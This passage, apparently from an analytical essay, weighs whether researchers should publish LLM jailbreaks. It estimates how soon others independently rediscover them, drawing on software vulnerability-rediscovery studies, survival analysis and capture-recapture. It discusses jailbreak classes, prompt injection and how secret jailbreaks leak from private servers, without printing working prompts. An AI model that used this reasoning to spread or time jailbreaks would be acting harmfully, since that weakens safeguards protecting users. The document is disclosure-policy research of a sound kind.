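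But this version of the calculation counts every hidden finder as an attacker. Rescorla assumed this deliberately, to make the case for disclosure as strong as possible. The assumption fits hobbyists badly, since most of them jailbreak models for fun. If only one finder in 20 would misuse the jailbreak, the relevant rate is 0.1 a month and the chance over three months is 26%, so staying silent is again the better choice. Rescorla also assumes that disclosure comes with a repair, and jailbreaks are often hard to repair. So whether to publish depends on how many of the finders would do harm, as well as on the rate of hidden finds.

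Even the rate at which people find flaws is uncertain. In June 2004 a critic on a mailing list told Rescorla that, in his experience, other people were likely to find the same flaws he did. Rescorla (2004) replied that how often people independently rediscover flaws was an open question that needed more study.

Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers deciding whether to publish a risky paper should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. They reject the defense, which researchers sometimes offer, that someone else would have published it soon. Suppose that papers about a jailbreak appear at a rate of 0.2 a month and hobbyists' public posts at 0.3. If one team keeps quiet, the public will learn of the jailbreak from someone else in two months on average. If every researcher keeps quiet, only the posts remain and the average wait is 3.3 months. The whole field's silence gains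 only 1.3 months more than one team's, because researchers can't stop hobbyists from posting.

### Forty people on a closed server

A serious objection to the claim that hidden finds make a paper less harmful is that most attackers don't know about those finds. Suppose forty people on a closed Discord server know a jailbreak that 10,000 people would misuse if they had it. Even if all forty are malicious, they are 0.4% of the 10,000, and a paper that prints the prompt could reach the other 9,960. On this view, the paper is responsible for nearly all the harm, and it matters little that others knew first.

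Shevlane and Dafoe support part of this argument. They warn against considering only the most capable attackers, and argue that a publication most helps people who can apply an idea but could not have found it themselves. They call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". The zone is very wide for a jailbreak prompt, because anyone who can paste text into a chatbot can use the prompt.

Knowledge can also stay inside one community for a long time. Clancy gives the example of Persi Diaconis, a Harvard mathematician who had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. At the end of the Cold War, he learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems. A language barrier and the Iron Curtain are much stronger obstacles than a Discord invitation, but the example shows that one group's knowledge doesn't automatically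 reach everyone else.

The forty members may matter more than a group that small usually would, because they cared enough to look for jailbreaks and join a private group, and a few determined attackers can do more damage than thousands of curious people. Rescorla expects attackers who know of a software flaw early to choose the most valuable targets. But this argument depends on evidence that the members are attackers. Hobbyists who enjoy making a chatbot swear would do little damage even if there were four hundred of them.

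The better reply is that secrets leak. Suppose each of the forty members has a 1% chance per month of passing the jailbreak to the public. The chance that they all keep it secret is about 67% after one month and 9% after six, and on average it leaks after two and a half months. Real leaks can take about that long or somewhat longer. The "Anarchy" prompts, for example, spent 109 days on Discord before they reached websites. Rescorla mentions an estimate of about a month for software flaws, but says there is no good data.

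Adding these leaks to the papers and public posts in the earlier example gives the public 0.9 opportunities a month to learn of the jailbreak, which cuts the average wait from two months to 1.1. Publishing a paper today would therefore bring the jailbreak to most attackers about a month early. Using the true discovery lag of half a month would understate this effect, because another person can find the jailbreak without the public learning of it. The publication-only lag of five months would overstate it, because the public can also learn of the jailbreak through leaks and public posts.

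The server's size affects how soon the jailbreak leaks, but it is weak evidence of the discovery rate, since most members probably just read about the jailbreak there.

As the objection says, a hidden find reduces a paper's harm only so far as it would have reached other attackers anyway, but this matters mainly when the paper publishes a working prompt. Rescorla cites research on software in which attacks were relatively rare when only a description of a flaw was public, and rose dramatically once attackers had tools to exploit it. A jailbreak prompt is such a tool, so a researcher who learns of the server could send the prompt to the developer and publish only a general description. The developer would then learn what the forty already know, and most of the other 9,960 would still need someone to write them a prompt.

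## Correcting a lag estimate for finds nobody published

Publication dates can't show how many finders kept quiet, so correcting the lag estimate requires another kind of record. Software security researchers have looked for such records for about twenty years, because anyone who keeps a software flaw secret wants to know how soon somebody else will find it.

### Flaws that people found twice

Microsoft's security bulletins often name the people who reported a flaw. In *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005), Ozment used the bulletins to count flaws with more than one independent finder. From 2002 to 2004 Microsoft credited somebody for 182 flaws, and 14 of these (7.7%) had two or three independent finders. Ozment counted a flaw only if at least one finder had said, in a public report or by email, that they had found it independently.

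Ozment expected the true share to be higher. Finders gain little by reporting a flaw again after Microsoft has released a fix, so the bulletins mostly record finds made during the few months it takes to produce one. Microsoft may also have left out some of the later finders. He could date a second report in only five of the 14 cases, and the gaps between reports ranged from about six days to more than a year.

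Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris built a much larger dataset for *Taking Stock*, using the bug records of four software projects. They looked mainly at serious flaws and counted a rediscovery when two parties reported the same flaw.

| Software | Flaws | Flaws with a second finder | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft products, 2002–2004 (Ozment) | 182 | 14 | 7.7% |
| Chrome, 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
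| Android, 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox, 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL, 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |

Their first version, from July 2017, put the rates for Chrome and Firefox about three percentage points higher. For Chrome, they had trusted the database's "duplicate" labels, but some of those marked repeat reports by one person or by Google's automatic testing program. They later removed these repeats by hand. A study of jailbreaks could make the same mistake by counting one person's two Reddit accounts as two people.

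Bug records also omit real rediscoveries. In 2014 two teams independently found Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, within days of each other. OpenSSL's records list only one of them, so the table's two rediscoveries don't include the best-known one in the field.

### A private stockpile

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND report, is based on information about 207 exploits that a group of security researchers had kept private. An exploit is a program that takes advantage of a flaw. The group supplied the information, and some of its members had worked for governments. Three analysts then spent 30 to 45 minutes on each flaw, searching for signs that an outsider had found it and made it public.

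RAND's yearly rate, 5.76%, is the share of the stockpile that outsiders had published in a typical year. The share was 0.87% for 90-day periods and 40% for the whole 14 years. In *Taking Stock*, 9.5% of the Chrome flaws and 20.2% of the Android flaws had a second finder within three months, 11 and 23 times the stockpile's 90-day rate.

Part of the difference comes from what each team counted. In Chrome, a second report to Google counted as a rediscovery even if the public heard nothing until the flaw was fixed, while an outsider's find of a flaw in the private stockpile counted only once it was public. The flaws also differed. The private group wanted flaws it could turn into working exploits, and Ablon and Bogart suggest that such researchers look for different flaws with different methods. Public bug records contain more easy-to-find flaws. Bugcrowd, a company that runs bug bounties, told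 Herr and colleagues that 16.9% of its most serious flaws had more than one finder, compared with 28.1% in the next category down.

Someone deciding how quickly to repair a reported flaw should use the rate from the bug records, while someone wondering whether a rival already has a particular secret exploit should use the rate from the stockpile. Neither rate includes second finders who told nobody.

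### What carries over to language models

For jailbreaks, as for software, the best list of rediscoveries is probably the developer's inbox. Ozment's reasons for rediscovery in software also apply to jailbreaks. People use similar tools, they rush to try a newly announced type of attack, and a newly released product has obvious weaknesses that many users will run into, so finds come in bunches. Ozment's *Improving Vulnerability Discovery Models* criticizes existing models mainly for treating each find as independent of the others, and the simple thinning model has the same fault.

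The percentages don't apply to jailbreaks. People probably rediscover jailbreaks far more often than serious browser flaws, because anybody can type a jailbreak, while finding such a flaw takes skill. Rediscoveries are also easier to identify in software, because an engineer can trace two reports to the same code. The number of jailbreak rediscoveries depends on how broadly someone defines a class of jailbreak.

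A software repair usually removes the flaw, which gives the count a clear end, but a class of jailbreaks can keep working after many individual prompts are blocked. The time scales also differ, since the exploits in the private stockpile lasted 6.9 years on average and ChatGPT is not yet four years old.

### Intervals instead of dates

People find a jailbreak on or before the day they post it, but they can't find it before they have access to the model. The public's first find therefore falls between the model's release and the earliest dated record.

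This interval is sometimes very narrow. Pliny the Prompter posted a jailbreak for GPT-4o about four hours after the launch, so it was first used publicly on that model within those four hours. But the first recorded "Anarchy" prompt appeared four months after ChatGPT's release, and someone could have written it at any time in between.

Software researchers also use release dates as a starting point. *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010) studies the time from a software version's release to the disclosure of its fourth flaw.

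The release date is a safe earliest date only for finds by the public in that model, since staff and invited testers have access earlier. A class of failure may also be older than the model, as role play was when ChatGPT came out. The interval for a class should therefore start with the release of the first public model that had the weakness, which can make it much wider.

To see how intervals affect a lag estimate, suppose a developer releases a model on 1 March. Ann posts a jailbreak for it on 20 March, and Carla independently posts the same one on 10 June. Carla's saved conversations show she was still trying and failing on 1 June.

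| | Earliest possible | Latest possible |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's find | 1 March | 20 March |
| Carla's find | 1 June | 10 June |
| Time between them | 73 days | 101 days |

Using only the dates of the posts would give 82 days, which is reasonable but looks more exact than it is. Without Carla's saved conversations, we could not tell when she found the jailbreak. It could have been any time since the release, perhaps even before Ann found it, so the time between their finds could be anything from zero to 101 days.

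### Survival analysis

Medical researchers often have to estimate how long patients live when some are still alive at the end of a study. Leaving those patients out would make the average too short, so survival analysis includes them. Ablon and Bogart used this method because more than half of the flaws they studied were still unknown to the public.

Their main tool was the Kaplan-Meier method, which recalculates the share still surviving after each failure. Suppose a team tracks ten secret jailbreaks and an outsider finds one in month three, so 90% are still secret. In month four the team loses track of two. In month six an outsider finds one of the remaining seven, so the team multiplies 90% by 6/7 and gets 77%. The two lost jailbreaks count until the team loses track of them, then drop out without being counted as found.

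Of the 207 exploits, 127 had the dates and status this method needs. A quarter of the flaws were public within 1.51 years and half within 5.07 years, while another quarter lasted more than 9.53 years. Many of the flaws had not yet become public, so Ablon and Bogart had to assume a constant risk of discovery to get the average of 6.9 years. Some of their dates were also rough. If they knew only the month the group found a flaw, they used the first day of that month, and for a few dates they relied on somebody's memory.

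If the risk of a flaw becoming public is constant, an average of 6.9 years means that about 13% of flaws become public in the first year, more than twice the 5.76% from the same study. The 5.76% is the median across many year-long periods, whereas the 6.9-year average comes from a survival curve that follows each flaw from the day the group found it. A yearly rate therefore means little unless the writer says how they calculated it.

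The same approach works with intervals. Let *S*(*t*) be the chance that a lag is longer than *t*. Each case then contributes one term:

- A lag known to lie between *a* and *b* contributes *S*(*a*) − *S*(*b*).
- A failure that nobody has rediscovered after a time *c* contributes *S*(*c*).

The best estimate maximizes the product of all the terms. Researchers who don't want to assume a formula for *S* can use Turnbull's method, a version of Kaplan-Meier for intervals.

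Suppose there are three failures. One is Ann and Carla's, with a lag between 73 and 101 days. Another has records 20 days apart, but the true lag could be anything up to 30. Nobody has rediscovered the last one after 200 days. If finds come at a steady rate *r* a day, *S*(*t*) is e^(−*rt*) and the product is

(e^(−73*r*) − e^(−101*r*)) × (1 − e^(−30*r*)) × e^(−200*r*).

This is largest when *r* is about 0.0066, which gives an average lag of about 150 days. Averaging the two completed gaps, using the dates of the posts, gives 51 days. Most of the difference comes from the failure that nobody has rediscovered. With only three cases, a rough 95% range for the average runs from about 40 days to more than three years.

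The method assumes that the cases that drop out are like the ones that stay. Researchers who spoke to Ablon and Bogart said that most of their exploits stopped working because the developer changed the code for other reasons, and only a minority because somebody rediscovered the flaw. A new version of a model can disable a jailbreak in the same way. But developers probably block the most popular jailbreaks first, and these may be the easiest to find. If so, the ones that stay under observation are unusually hard to find, and the estimated lag is too long.

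Survival analysis also doesn't correct for people who find a flaw without publishing it. An exploit in the stockpile counted as found only when an outsider had made the flaw public, so the average of 6.9 years measures the time to publication. If only one outside finder in ten published, the average time to the next find, published or not, would be about eight months.

### Capture and recapture

Biologists can estimate the size of an animal population, including the animals they never see. For example, they catch 60 fish in a pond, mark them and put them back. Later they catch 40 fish and find marks on 24, or 60%. If the 40 are a fair sample, the original 60 were about 60% of all the fish, so the pond holds about 100.

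Two lists of jailbreaks can take the place of the two catches. Suppose a list from online communities has 60 attack classes, a list from academic papers has 40, and 24 classes are on both. (These numbers are invented.) The estimated total is

60 × 40 / 24 = 100.

The two lists contain 76 different classes between them, which leaves about 24 on neither. Chance alone gives the total a standard 95% range of roughly 80 to 120, so the lists could be missing anywhere from about 4 to about 44 classes.

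The formula requires independent lists, and lists of jailbreaks seldom are independent. If the researchers also read the forums and add ten community classes that they had not found themselves, the academic list grows to 50 and the overlap to 34. The estimate falls to 60 × 50 / 34, or about 88, and the number of missing classes appears to fall from 24 to 12, even though nobody has discovered a new class.

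Removing every class for which a paper cites a forum would correct this only if the researchers had learned of each class there. Some will have found a class themselves and cited an older post out of courtesy. Wrongly removing six such classes from the original lists would shrink the academic list to 34 and the overlap to 18, raising the estimate to 113.

The estimate can be too low even without copying, because some classes are easy enough for everyone to find. Suppose there are 100 classes, half of them easy and half hard. The communities find 45 of the easy ones and 15 of the hard ones, while the researchers find 35 and five. The lists still have 60 and 40 classes, but about 33 will be on both. The estimate is then 73, which misses most of the hard classes.

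Specialisation instead makes the estimate too high. If 20 of the 100 classes need access to a model's internal numbers, the communities may find none of them. Suppose the communities find 60 of the other 80, and the researchers find 24 of those 80 and 16 of the 20. Only about 18 classes will be on both lists, which gives an estimate of 133. An investigator can reduce this error by estimating plain-language attacks separately.

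Even a good estimate covers only classes that could have appeared on a list. It therefore leaves out any class that a group keeps secret or that a confidentiality agreement covers.

The result is a number of classes, but correcting the lag estimate requires *p*, the chance that a single find leaves a record. If *k* people find a class and each leaves a record with probability *p*, the class gets onto a list with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. In the invented example, the community list contains 60% of all classes.

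| Finders per class (*k*) | Chance that one find leaves a record (*p*) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 10 | 9% |
| 100 | 0.9% |

Capture-recapture gives an upper limit of 60% for *p* here. In the simple model, the true lag is *p* times the lag between records, so it would be at most 60% as long. A closer estimate of the lag would require estimating how many people find a typical class.

### Chat logs

Conversation logs can include people who never post anything. In *WildTeaming at Scale*, Jiang and colleagues (2024) searched real users' chatbot logs for jailbreak tactics and reported about 5,700 clusters of them, which they described as novel.

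That number isn't comparable with a count of attack classes, because a cluster of similar descriptions is a much narrower unit. Inie and colleagues' catalogue has only 34 techniques, so each would have to cover well over 100 clusters on average. A different grouping rule would also give a different number of clusters.

"Novel" also needs care. Jiang and colleagues compared their attacks with existing jailbreaking methods. This can show that researchers had overlooked a tactic, but not that the user in the log was the first to think of it, since the user may have pasted it from Reddit.

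The logs would be more useful for estimating *p*. An investigator could collect the jailbreaks in a timestamped log, remove those that closely match an earlier public post, and check how many of the rest ever appeared in public. If 200 remained and their authors had posted ten of them, *p* would be about 5%. Some of the 200 would still be copies from private servers. People who agree to have their conversations recorded may also behave differently from other users, and users with something to hide will probably go elsewhere.

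### Better records for future finds

Researchers can't improve old records much, but they can collect better data in future through forward tracking, in which a team keeps a secret list of failures and waits for other people to find them. If the average lag is six months, outsiders should find about 17 out of 20 within a year. The team knows exactly when each lag starts, and it also learns about failures that nobody rediscovers.

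The experiment requires somebody to keep quiet about a failure while users are exposed to it. Telling the developer reduces the danger, but a fix may end the experiment. The team also has to watch many platforms for months, and will still miss anyone who finds the failure and tells nobody. A developer could track rediscoveries with less effort through its own bounty reports, though under OpenAI's confidentiality terms only the company could publish the results.

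Another option is a sealed deposit, which would let any finder use hashes the way a LessWrong commenter wanted developers to. The finder hashes the prompt together with the model's version and answer, and an independent service timestamps the hash. Adding a long random string to the text before hashing stops anyone from guessing a short prompt and checking the guess against the hash.

A deposit costs almost nothing, but it doesn't prove that the prompt worked or that the depositor thought of it. Someone could also deposit 1,000 vague ideas and reveal only the one that turned out to be right. A register could prevent this by showing how many deposits each person has made and opening them all after a fixed time. The bigger problem is that hobbyists who break chatbots for fun are unlikely to use a register.

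Interviews can cover past finds. An interviewer can ask when somebody found a jailbreak, where they got the idea and who else knew, and request saved conversations or messages to support the answers. They can also ask how many of the person's finds went unposted, and the answer is direct evidence about *p*. But interviewers usually find people through their posts, so the people they interview post more than average and the estimate of *p* will be too high.

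Interviews are slow but should happen soon. Ozment contacted finders within about three years of their reports and still could not get every date, because some did not reply and others did not remember.

### What a lag estimate should report

None of these methods gives a reliable value for *p* on its own, so an honest estimate has to show how much depends on it. Anyone who publishes a discovery lag should do five things:

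1. Name the unit (a prompt, technique, class or cause) and say where its boundaries are.
2. List the sources searched and the dates they cover, including any that turned up nothing.
3. Grade the evidence for each date, and give an interval if the day of the find is uncertain.
4. Explain why the later finder probably did not learn of the failure from the earlier one.
5. Give the lag for several values of *p*, along with the number of gaps behind it.

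For prompt injection, the gap between Cefalu's report and Goodside's posts was 131 days. If that gap were typical, the simple model would give these lags:

| Share of finds that leave a record (*p*) | Estimated discovery lag |
|---|---|
| 100% | 131 days |
| 50% | 66 days |
| 10% | 13 days |
| 1% | About a day |

The number of gaps matters as much as *p*. Even if every find left a record, a single gap of 131 days would be compatible with a true average of anywhere from 36 days to 14 years. Ten gaps with the same average would narrow that range to 77 to 273 days.
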